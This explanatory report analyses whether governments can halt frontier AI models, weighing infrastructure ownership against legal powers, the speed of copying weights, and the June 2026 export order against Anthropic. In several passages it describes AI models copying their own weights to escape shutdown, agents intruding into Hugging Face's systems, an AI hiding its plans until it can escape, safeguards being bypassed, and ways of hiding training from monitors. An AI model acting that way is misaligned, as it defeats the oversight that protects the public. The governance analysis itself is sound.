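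If hospitals and ministries run on a company's servers, officials may accept a narrower order or a later deadline to avoid disrupting them, even if the company threatens no one. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own models to influence public opinion. He notes that their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect to gain enormously from it.

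Step 5 doesn't depend on the other four, because a developer could be indispensable while renting every chip, or own its power plants and have few customers who would miss it. Ownership adds most to a developer's bargaining power when it also hosts many other organisations' services, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do.

These critics also think that states still have some power over the companies. Brennan and colleagues call the industry's power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption" and cite the US government's antitrust victories over Google. Bremmer acknowledges that Washington restricted chip exports and that China brought its technology companies under control. He now worries more about companies fusing with the state than about companies escaping it. In that case, a government might be able to halt a model but not want to.

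### The strong and weak versions

Barnett distinguishes futures where restraining AI is effectively impossible from those where it is possible but requires great economic, political or social sacrifice. The claim that ownership weakens the state has a strong and a weak version that differ in the same way. The strong version is that a government loses the ability to halt a model because the developer owns the infrastructure. The weak version is that the government can still halt the model, but this takes longer and requires more sacrifice than if the infrastructure had separate owners.

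The weak version has much more support among these authors. Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI, and developers' ownership of power, cables and datacenters is not one of them. He does list the companies' political influence, but he classes it as reversible, whereas he thinks the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo.

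The strong version also needs an explanation of why force would fail. Police can enter a power plant whoever owns it, and a government that can seize a building can switch off the machines inside without the owner's consent. The best answer is that force might come too late to stop a model that is about to copy itself to other servers. For a threat that fast, the weak claim implies the strong one. But ordering a utility to act also takes time, so the strong version holds only if the developer's ownership causes the delay that lets the model escape.

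If a government had clearly stopped an unwilling company that owned all its infrastructure, and kept it stopped, that would refute the strong version as a general rule. The company need not be an AI developer, although a telephone network is easier to keep shut down than a file that anyone can copy. A company that obeyed at once would be weaker evidence, because the government would have overcome no resistance. Finding no failed halts would prove little if governments had not tried. Barnett warns that governments may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it.

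Testing the weak version requires comparing integrated companies with companies that depend on outside suppliers. The weak version would be wrong if governments stopped the integrated companies just as quickly and cheaply, and cut off no more bystanders in the process. It would also be wrong if utilities, carriers and cloud providers seldom disconnected a customer who objected, since integration would then remove an option that rarely worked. The companies would need to be of similar size and subject to similar laws, because a rich company's lawyers could cause delays whether or not it owned its infrastructure.

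## The case that large integrated owners are easier to stop

Some researchers who want governments to be able to halt AI would prefer that a few large companies, rather than many small ones, own its hardware. Their reasoning comes from compute governance, which means controlling AI through the computing power ("compute") it needs. Two other arguments lead to a similar conclusion. A company with expensive property in a country has more to lose by defying its government than a company that can leave, and a government can deal with one owner more easily than with separate utilities, carriers and landlords.

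### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. It gives four reasons. Compute is detectable, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips and a huge power supply. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up how many operations each one performs per second. Finally, only a few companies make the chips, and TSMC, the largest, depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies.

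Chips are much easier to withhold than data or algorithms that somebody has already published. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A chip, however, is a physical object that very few factories can make, and it can't do two jobs at once.

Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Based on power figures from Sastry and colleagues, those chips would draw more than 75 MW before cooling. Sastry and colleagues also cite an estimate that only about 140 datacenters above 100 MW existed in 2023.

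Sastry and colleagues suggest that if a deployed model turned out to be dangerous, regulators could work with the company supplying its computing to shut it down immediately. Authorities already do something similar with websites that sell illegal drugs, shutting down the servers because the people behind the sites are often anonymous.

### A few large clouds or many small buyers

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett warns that governments are losing the ability to restrain AI, yet he recommends keeping chips with the largest cloud companies. Governments could limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power remotely. Small companies could still use the chips, which would stay in a few large datacenters that officials can track.

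Barnett argues that if many small buyers already had the chips, moving those chips into monitored sites later would be much harder. He considers it difficult to regain track of lost hardware, but less difficult to reverse the companies' political influence.

Governments may be unable to halt AI even if they can track the owners of most chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, argues that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The five largest hyperscalers own 71% of this, and others own the equivalent of nearly 6 million H100s. In principle, that is enough for more than 90 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations each, although the chips are spread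 across many owners.

The number of chips needed for a given model also keeps falling. The proposed treaty cites a historical trend of better algorithms cutting the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 60,000 chips today would take about 2,200 in three years, and a site with that few chips would be much easier to hide.

The most capable models will probably stay with large companies longer than weaker ones. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, expect a small number of developers to keep making the best models as long as extra compute keeps improving them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers could try to escape monitoring by spreading a training run across many small sites. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) expects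 hyperscalers to adopt any such method that proves useful and to keep their lead. Concentration therefore helps a government most when it is trying to stop the next frontier model. It helps much less against somebody reproducing an older model, which may also be dangerous.

### Concentration and integration

Barnett's recommendation favours large owners, but not necessarily integrated ones. Concentration means that few companies own a particular layer, such as the chips, whether or not they own other layers too. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its analysis of the European Union, and argues that concentration matters more when one company's control extends across layers. An industry can have either without the other:

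| | Separate layers | Integrated layers |
|---|---|---|
| Few owners | Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses. Easy to find, with an outside company to order. | SpaceXAI's own models at Colossus 2. Easy to find, but the developer also runs the site. |
| Many owners | Small companies with their own chips in shared datacenters. Hard to track, with many outside companies to order. | Small companies with their own chips, buildings and generators. Hard to track, with few outside companies to order. |

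Barnett's proposal would keep chips in the top row. It would also add an intermediary, a cloud company, between small customers and the chips they use.

Integration undermines one of the four properties that make compute governable. Sastry and colleagues explain that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, most crudely by disconnecting its network or power. A government can order a cloud company that holds the chips to cut off a developer, but a developer that holds its own chips would have to cut itself off. The chips remain just as easy to find and count.

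A single owner might make it easier to detect a developer that splits a training run into pieces to hide its size. Heim and colleagues think a provider could spot this relatively easily within its own datacenters, because it can see all of them, but that it would be much harder to spot across several providers. However, if the provider is also the developer, it would be hiding the run itself, and no other company would have as good a view of it.

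Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips that would stop working unless a regulator kept renewing a digital licence. The chips would work the same way whoever owned them, which would avoid the problem of exclusion, but nobody has yet shown that the idea is robust.

### Property as a hostage

The argument from fixed assets applies more directly to integrated companies. A developer can send its weights abroad, but not a power plant or a buried cable. If it defies an order, the government can threaten to fine it, cancel its permits or, where the law allows, seize its sites.

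Large owners have a lot of investment that governments can threaten. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expected to spend about $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026), and companies were planning or building more than 3,000 datacenters in the United States.

Companies with large sites also continue to depend on officials. Marketplace (2025) reports that state utility commissions set electricity rates and have a say in whether infrastructure permits and upgrades go ahead. A developer that generates its own power depends less on these commissions, so building a power plant removes some of the government's routine leverage, although it also gives the government more property to threaten.

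A company's property gives the government leverage only if the company believes the government might take it. Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by ignoring an order and lose $40 billion if the government seized its sites. On those figures alone, it would do better to obey only if it put the chance of seizure above 5%. SpaceXAI's turbines near Memphis kept running through lawsuits and a congressional inquiry, which suggests that a company can have a lot of property at stake and still not expect officials to shut it down.

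Tenants also have a lot to lose, so the difference between them and owners is probably smaller than the value of the owners' property suggests. If the government closed the sites Anthropic uses, the company could still owe much of the roughly $900 billion it has committed to spend. It would also struggle to leave the country, since most of the world's AI chips are in American datacenters, according to Barnett.

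Developers with existing sites can also still build new ones elsewhere. Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers*, expects the 2026 elections to push new datacenters out of some states and into others. This weakens state governments more than the federal government, because a developer that moves to another state is still under federal law. Moving abroad is a greater problem, and Heim and colleagues warn that strict rules in one country could drive cloud companies and their customers to countries with laxer rules.

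The threat also only works on people. If a model has escaped its developer's control, the developer probably wants to stop it too, so threatening the developer's power plants won't help. At most, the threat gives the developer a reason to prepare a way to shut down its models before one escapes.

### One order or many

Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, among others. If Anthropic refused to stop a model that ran on all their chips, the government would have to order each supplier to cut the model off. To stop a model that Google runs only on its own chips, the government could send one order to Google.

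A halt can be less likely to succeed when several companies have to act. If five hosts each independently had a 95% chance of complying in time, the chance that all five would do so would be about 77%.

Extra parties give a government more chances to stop a model only if any one of them can stop it alone, as the case for intermediaries assumes. If the model runs at one site, either the datacenter's operator or its utility might be able to do that. But if copies run on several companies' servers, or the model's traffic can leave through several networks, every company has to act, so each extra company adds another way for the halt to fail.

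A government would probably start with the developer, which can stop its own jobs on rented chips as well as on chips it owns. If the developer is willing, the number of companies it rents from matters much less. But even a willing developer may not control every copy of its models. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to OpenAI's models on servers that OpenAI does not operate, and Epoch AI estimates that counting Microsoft's servers would add around 25% to OpenAI's compute. A government might therefore have to order Microsoft and Amazon to stop as well. Google offers its models through its own cloud, so a single order could cover both the developer and the host.

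When a halt relies on one owner, that owner can block all of it by refusing. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. A case against one defendant should be simpler than cases against five, but the model may keep running while the case proceeds.

### Where the two views make different predictions

Suppose small companies bought a large share of the world's AI chips and ran them in rented buildings on grid power. Halting AI would become harder if it depends on concentrated ownership, but should stay fairly easy if it depends on intermediaries, because each company would rely on a landlord and a utility.

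If owning fixed assets makes companies easier to stop, those with a lot of property in a country should obey its government faster than tenants do, but only where they expect it to punish defiance. Where companies expect no punishment, owners and tenants should behave much the same.

If the argument from fewer parties is right, a government can stop a service more completely when one company runs all of it. Telephone and internet shutdowns can test this. They should be easier to impose, and leave fewer connections working, in countries with two or three large network owners than in countries with dozens of small ones. It would count against the argument if a large owner with nearly all its property inside the country kept its network running for weeks after smaller companies had obeyed.

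## The case that law, speed and copies matter more than ownership

Suppose one company trains a model on a second company's chips, in a third company's building, with electricity from a public utility and a connection from an ordinary carrier. The developer owns none of this infrastructure, yet the government could still fail to halt the model. Officials might lack the legal power to order a shutdown, the order might come too late, or someone might already have copied the weights to a place the order does not reach. On this third view, such problems would decide whether most attempts to halt a model succeed, whoever owned the power plants and cables.

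### Fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint

Barnett offers the most systematic support for this view. He asks what could prevent governments from restraining AI if they later decided they had to. In the plan he considers, major states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather AI chips into monitored datacenters and check that their rivals were doing the same. He lists fifteen developments, or "pathways", that would make this plan far harder or impossible to carry out, sorts them into four groups and rates how difficult each would be to reverse.

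| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance | Subversion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | |
| Erosion of training limits | | Distributed training; failure of restrictions on research | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI paradigms and heavier use of computation at inference |
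| Dangerous models | | | Developing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing autonomous models |
| Political feasibility | AI companies' influence; states refusing international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | |

The list does not include ownership of power or cables. The closest item is the companies' influence, which Barnett expects to deepen society's dependence on AI and make states less willing to accept inspections.

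He is much more worried about the creation of a dangerous model. Eight of the other fourteen pathways could lead directly to one. Once it existed, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and inference needs far fewer chips.

Algorithmic progress could also make large infrastructure unnecessary for training. Barnett cites several estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given capability falls, ranging from threefold a year, the figure in the proposed treaty, to sixtyfold. At the sixtyfold rate, a training run that takes 60,000 chips today would take about 17 in two years, too few to need a private power plant.

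The absence of ownership from the list is weaker evidence than it looks, because Barnett is concerned with worldwide restraint that lasts for years, and a datacenter's private turbines matter little to that. He also assumes that a government can control the chips inside its borders. He suggests that, as a last resort, states could power off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. People who worry about ownership doubt that a government could make an unwilling owner comply.

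### Missing legal powers

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, surveyed forty AI laws, policies and company frameworks from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an AI agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools and services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. None of the rules in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

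If a developer sold its power plant to a utility, these rules would give officials no more authority over the plant than they have today. Officials would have to rely on electricity law, which Colgan and colleagues consider too slow. No American law or order written for AI lets the government halt a running system either. When the US government wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls.

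Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 publicly reported AI incidents. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 in the final analysis, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but was missing, the gap was mostly legal for harms such as fraud and deepfakes, meaning that someone could have intervened in practice but nobody had clear authority to. For physical harms and AI agents, the gap was mostly technical. Few of the incidents involved agents, so the sample is better evidence about everyday harms than about halting a frontier model.

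Legislatures can fill legal gaps, and Perez wants them to create an emergency power over infrastructure. Such a law might make ownership matter more than it does now. Officials may currently find a utility no easier to order than a developer, but under the new law they could order the utility to act if the developer refused.

### Why copies matter

The weights of the leading open models take up around a terabyte, according to Barnett. A single server can be enough to run such a model, as with Kimi K3.

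Ordinary training already produces many copies of a model. Developers run instances of it on different chips and save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, throughout the run. To eliminate the model, a government would have to find and delete all of these as well as the finished file.

Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Tamper-proof logs of the training run would not be enough, because someone might reconstruct the weights using physical signals from the chips, such as their power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. *Verifiable unlearning*, a branch of computer science that tries to prove a model has forgotten particular data, has the same problem. The method in *ZK-APEX* (2025) can prove that the model in use is the corrected one, but not that the owner erased the old one. The paper notes that secure deletion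 often requires trusted hardware.

American regulators have ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum to destroy face-recognition models it had trained on users' photographs without proper consent. It issued a similar order to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2024. In both cases, Perez points out, the FTC relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had complied. The threat of a perjury charge may keep executives honest, but their statements cannot rule out copies they do not know about, such as one taken by a thief or by the model itself.

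Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer matters who owned the datacenter where the model was trained. Hosting sites can remove the file, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. The developer also cannot see how people use their copies, because downloaded models have no central point where anyone could observe their use, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains.

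A model that could copy itself and find its own computing power would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet. He warns that these might not be enough.

### Why speed matters

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Over a link of 25 gigabits per second, copying it would take 320 seconds, or a little over five minutes. At one gigabit per second it would take about two and a quarter hours. The faster link outpaces almost any connection outside datacenters, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works.)

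Most legal deadlines are much longer. The table lists five that Perez describes, with the slowest connection that could copy a terabyte before each expired.

| Legal step | Time allowed | Slowest connection that copies a terabyte first |
|---|---|---|
| US export-control directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | 90 minutes | 1.5 gigabits per second |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act: an American platform removes intimate images after a valid request | 48 hours | 46 megabits per second |
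| EU AI Act: an operator corrects, withdraws or recalls a non-compliant system | At most 15 working days | 4.4 megabits per second |
| FTC order to Rite Aid | 45 days | 2.1 megabits per second |
| FTC order to Everalbum | 90 days | 1 megabit per second |

An ordinary home connection would beat every deadline except the first. The table also understates how long legal action takes, because each deadline is counted from the order or request, which comes after any investigation or hearing. But the EU and FTC deadlines were not designed for emergencies, and a company can always act before its deadline.

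Agencies can move faster than courts. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX immediately, without needing a judge's approval. But an AI system, unlike an aircraft, could copy itself. Perez concludes that courts and agencies are least equipped for a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act.

Finding the AI system that is causing harm can take longer than ordering it shut down. When about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, officials would not have known which company to order to act, whoever owned the datacenter. *If Anyone Builds It* expects a smarter-than-human AI to hide its plans until it could escape, so it might already be running in another country or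 on stolen computers by the time its operators noticed. This is a prediction about future systems, but the July incident shows that current ones can already act without their developer knowing what is happening.

The fastest shutdown switches will probably be automatic and belong to developers. OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. Such a switch could work within seconds whether OpenAI owned or rented the datacenter, but it would not help a government if OpenAI did not want to stop.

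Speed still matters much less for a training run that is weeks from completion, provided that nobody is moving the weights.

### How ownership affects copies and speed

Someone who thinks ownership matters could accept nearly all of this. The example of a developer whose suppliers are all separate companies shows that separate ownership does not guarantee a halt, but common ownership could still make a difference. Weights have to leave the datacenter before a copy can run elsewhere, usually by cable, and the company that runs the network decides how fast data can leave and where it can go.

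That control could help a government. If a developer limited all outgoing traffic from the servers that store its weights to 40 megabits per second, stealing a terabyte would take more than two days, giving officials time to act. A developer that owns its datacenters can also share its weights with fewer companies. Anthropic's models run on servers belonging to several other companies, and the weights could be stolen from any of them.

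The same control could also help a developer hide copies. Barnett suggests asking internet service providers to look for suspicious transfers that might reveal a training run spread over many sites. A provider cannot watch traffic on a cable that the developer owns and runs between its own buildings. If the transfer used an outside carrier, encryption would hide its contents, but the carrier could still report that a very large file had moved and where it went.

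Inspectors face a similar problem inside the datacenter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the most promising way to monitor every use of a model is to keep its weights in a few monitored locations, with security strong enough to withstand the developer itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests cameras, records from the datacenter's suppliers and checks of the building's design for hidden rooms. A developer that owns the site holds the plans and camera footage, whereas the landlord of a rented site would have its own plans and footage. The suppliers' records would exist in either case.

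Perez finds that under almost every AI rule, governments already depend on the regulated company for the information that would justify a stop. Aviation and rail regulators also rely on companies' information, but they have institutions for questioning it. Inspection would reduce this dependence. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to periodic datacenter inspections or continuous monitoring, but they say that chips able to verify their own location do not even have working prototypes. A government that gave inspectors the right to enter private datacenters and examine private networks could therefore recover much of what it loses when developers stop using outside landlords and carriers.

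Ownership matters most while the weights are only on the developer's own systems. Once a copy exists elsewhere, a government cannot stop it by controlling the original site.

### The questions in dispute

How much ownership adds to the problems of law, speed and copies depends on several disputed questions about what governments and companies can do:

- Do developers obey orders to stop? If they almost always do, a government will rarely need a utility or carrier to act against them.
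- Can the law require developers to build and maintain a shutdown capability? This could make a halt much faster, but the developer might still be the one operating the switch.
- Can governments cut networks and electricity in time, and does it matter whether the cables and power plants are private? Wartime controls, internet shutdowns and electricity law all bear on this.
- Can governments separate the layers again, or force an owner to share them? Even if they can, the remedy might take so many years that it would be useless in an emergency.
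- Would governments dare to order a halt if hospitals, businesses and their own ministries depended on the company they had to shut down?

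## Whether a government can order a developer to stop

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models, and Anthropic shut both down for every customer the same day. This is the best evidence so far on whether frontier developers obey orders to stop. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer refused, and the order did not involve a training run.

### The June 2026 order

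Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model, to a limited group of users. Fable 5 had safeguards against use in cyberattacks, but researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, found a way around them. Anthropic later wrote that the researchers' report had prompted the government to act, according to Newsday (2026).

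At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company would need a licence before letting any foreigner, in any country, use either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Perez says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

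The order still allowed Americans to use both models. But Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones at such short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so it disabled the models for everyone. Amazon's cloud division, which also offered them, said late that evening that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic's other models kept running.

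Anthropic obeyed but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the technique had found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

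The two sides then held daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On June 26 Lutnick cited "significant progress" and allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. In return, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1, but restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved.

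A government request was enough to get OpenAI to limit its June 26 release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". By October the administration had a framework for frontier models, which officials had not published. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes it as de facto licensing. A developer that needs the government's goodwill to release its next model has a reason to cooperate over the current one, whether or not it owns its datacenters.

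### The legal basis and the doubts about it

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Under export-control law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that this rule on "deemed exports" is why the order was based on users' nationality rather than their location.

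Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A Commerce regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The law firm Mayer Brown sees several problems with this. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. A January 2025 rule covered model weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. People who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive its weights, and Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department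 did not already have it. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered every foreign national.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had carried out the consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires, and whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before sending the letter.

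Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued to overturn the order. It argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the 2018 Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls about a week later.

None of these doubts delayed the shutdown, because Anthropic obeyed the order before arguing about it. They would matter more if a developer kept its model running and argued in court that the order was void.

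### What the order did not test

Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to comply. Two days before the letter arrived, it had said the government should have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, according to The Express Tribune. It had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and a criminal case would have alarmed investors.

Anthropic itself asked Amazon to revoke access, so the government did not have to order Amazon to do so. The case therefore shows how quickly a cloud provider can help stop a model when its customer asks, but not whether it would act against the customer's wishes. If Anthropic had refused, Commerce could probably have sent Amazon a similar letter, since Amazon was also giving foreigners access. If Google refused to withdraw a model that it offered only through its own cloud, Commerce would have no other company to send a letter to.

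Amazon's researchers also gave the government information that Anthropic had not, as supporters of independent intermediaries would hope. But they found the flaw by getting around the model's safeguards, not by reading Amazon's power bills or server records. An outside researcher with access to the model could have found it even if Anthropic had owned every server.

The order restricted who could use two finished models, but it did not require Anthropic to delete their weights or stop training their successors. Export controls could interfere with training indirectly, because a developer might need a licence before its foreign employees could work on a controlled model. Mayer Brown thinks a broad reading of the June letter would cover such internal work. A laboratory that suddenly lost many of its researchers might have to pause, but its American staff could legally continue training. This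 is true whether the developer owns or rents its chips, because the restriction applies to people.

### A developer that did refuse

Four months before the export-control letter, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose, as it would not agree to Claude's use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to accept.

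When the deadline came, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. He also declared that nobody who did business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Taken literally, this would have barred Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the military, from supplying Anthropic with most of its computing. Anthropic could then have lost the chips it used to train its models and serve its customers.

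The formal designation was much narrower. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic could still train models and sell them to everyone else. Such a designation is a refusal to buy, so it cannot halt a model outside the government's supply chain.

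Hegseth's broader announcement most clearly shows how renting can expose a developer to pressure. A ban on dealing with military contractors would endanger a company far less if it owned its datacenters and power plants. It would still need chips, fuel and spare parts, but it could keep running its existing models for some time. This supports the view that ownership weakens the state's power over developers, although it is unclear whether Hegseth could lawfully have enforced such a ban.

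The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On March 26 a federal judge in California suspended the designation made under one of the laws, as Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court hearing the other case. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August the judge ruled that the Pentagon had engaged in "unlawful retaliation". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* (Thayer, 2026) objects that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

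The appeals court in Washington left the other designation in force while it heard the case, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military decisions during an active conflict. On September 25 it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

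A company that objects to an order can therefore refuse to obey, or it can obey and ask a judge to suspend the order. Going to court is safer for the company and could still defeat a halt. The California judge suspended one designation 22 days after Anthropic received notice of it. If a judge suspended an order to stop a three-month training run that quickly, the developer would lose about a quarter of its schedule and then finish the model. To prevent this, the government would need to convince the judge that suspending the order until a final ruling would be too dangerous, as the Pentagon did in the appeals court in Washington.

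### Emergency powers, production orders and injunctions

American officials have other legal tools, but Congress designed none of them to stop a training run. The table lists the maximum penalties under each law, with those in the European Union's AI Act for comparison.

| Power | Could it stop a training run? | Penalty for defying it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Only indirectly, through foreign staff | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for a wilful violation, plus civil fines |
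| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Perhaps, if foreign property is involved | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for a wilful violation, plus civil fines |
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, by reassigning chips | Up to $10,000 and one year in prison |
| Court injunction | Yes, if the run breaks a law | Fines or jail for contempt, set by the court |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Probably not before the model is on the market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

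A fine of $1 million means little to a company that spends billions on a datacenter, though fines for separate violations can add up. Prison is a more serious threat, and executives face it personally even if their company owns its power plant.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block or prohibit transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A president could use the act to cut a developer off from foreign customers, investors or suppliers. It would be much harder to use against an American company training a model in the United States on its own chips.

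This law could be easier to use against a developer that rents its datacenters. OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio belongs to a company owned by Japan's SoftBank, and Australian and Singaporean investors will own Anthropic's Theseus datacenters. A president might be able to block those leases because of the foreign ownership. The same argument would be weaker against sites that SpaceXAI owns itself, unless foreign investors held a share.

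Courts may not accept such a broad use of the Act. The Supreme Court struck down the core of the emergency tariffs that President Trump imposed under it. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that courts are sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous laws. A president who stretched the Act from trade to domestic AI training would invite the same objection.

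The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. It was due to expire that September, but the administration was still invoking it in October to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). It gives the president three relevant powers:

- The government can put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders. Agencies do this routinely.
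- The president can make a company accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the national defence requires. The government rationed metals this way during the Korean War but has seldom used the allocation power since.
- The government can demand information. President Biden used this power in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs, under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

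Of these, allocation comes closest to a power to halt training. A president might order the owner of a datacenter to give its chips to government work, leaving none for the training run. If the developer rented the chips, the order could go to its cloud provider, which might welcome the government as a replacement customer. A developer that owned its chips would have to carry out the order itself. Either way, the government would be using a law meant to increase production in order to stop it. Rozenshtein considers the wording on allocation very broad but largely untested, and a judge might decide that Congress never intended this use.

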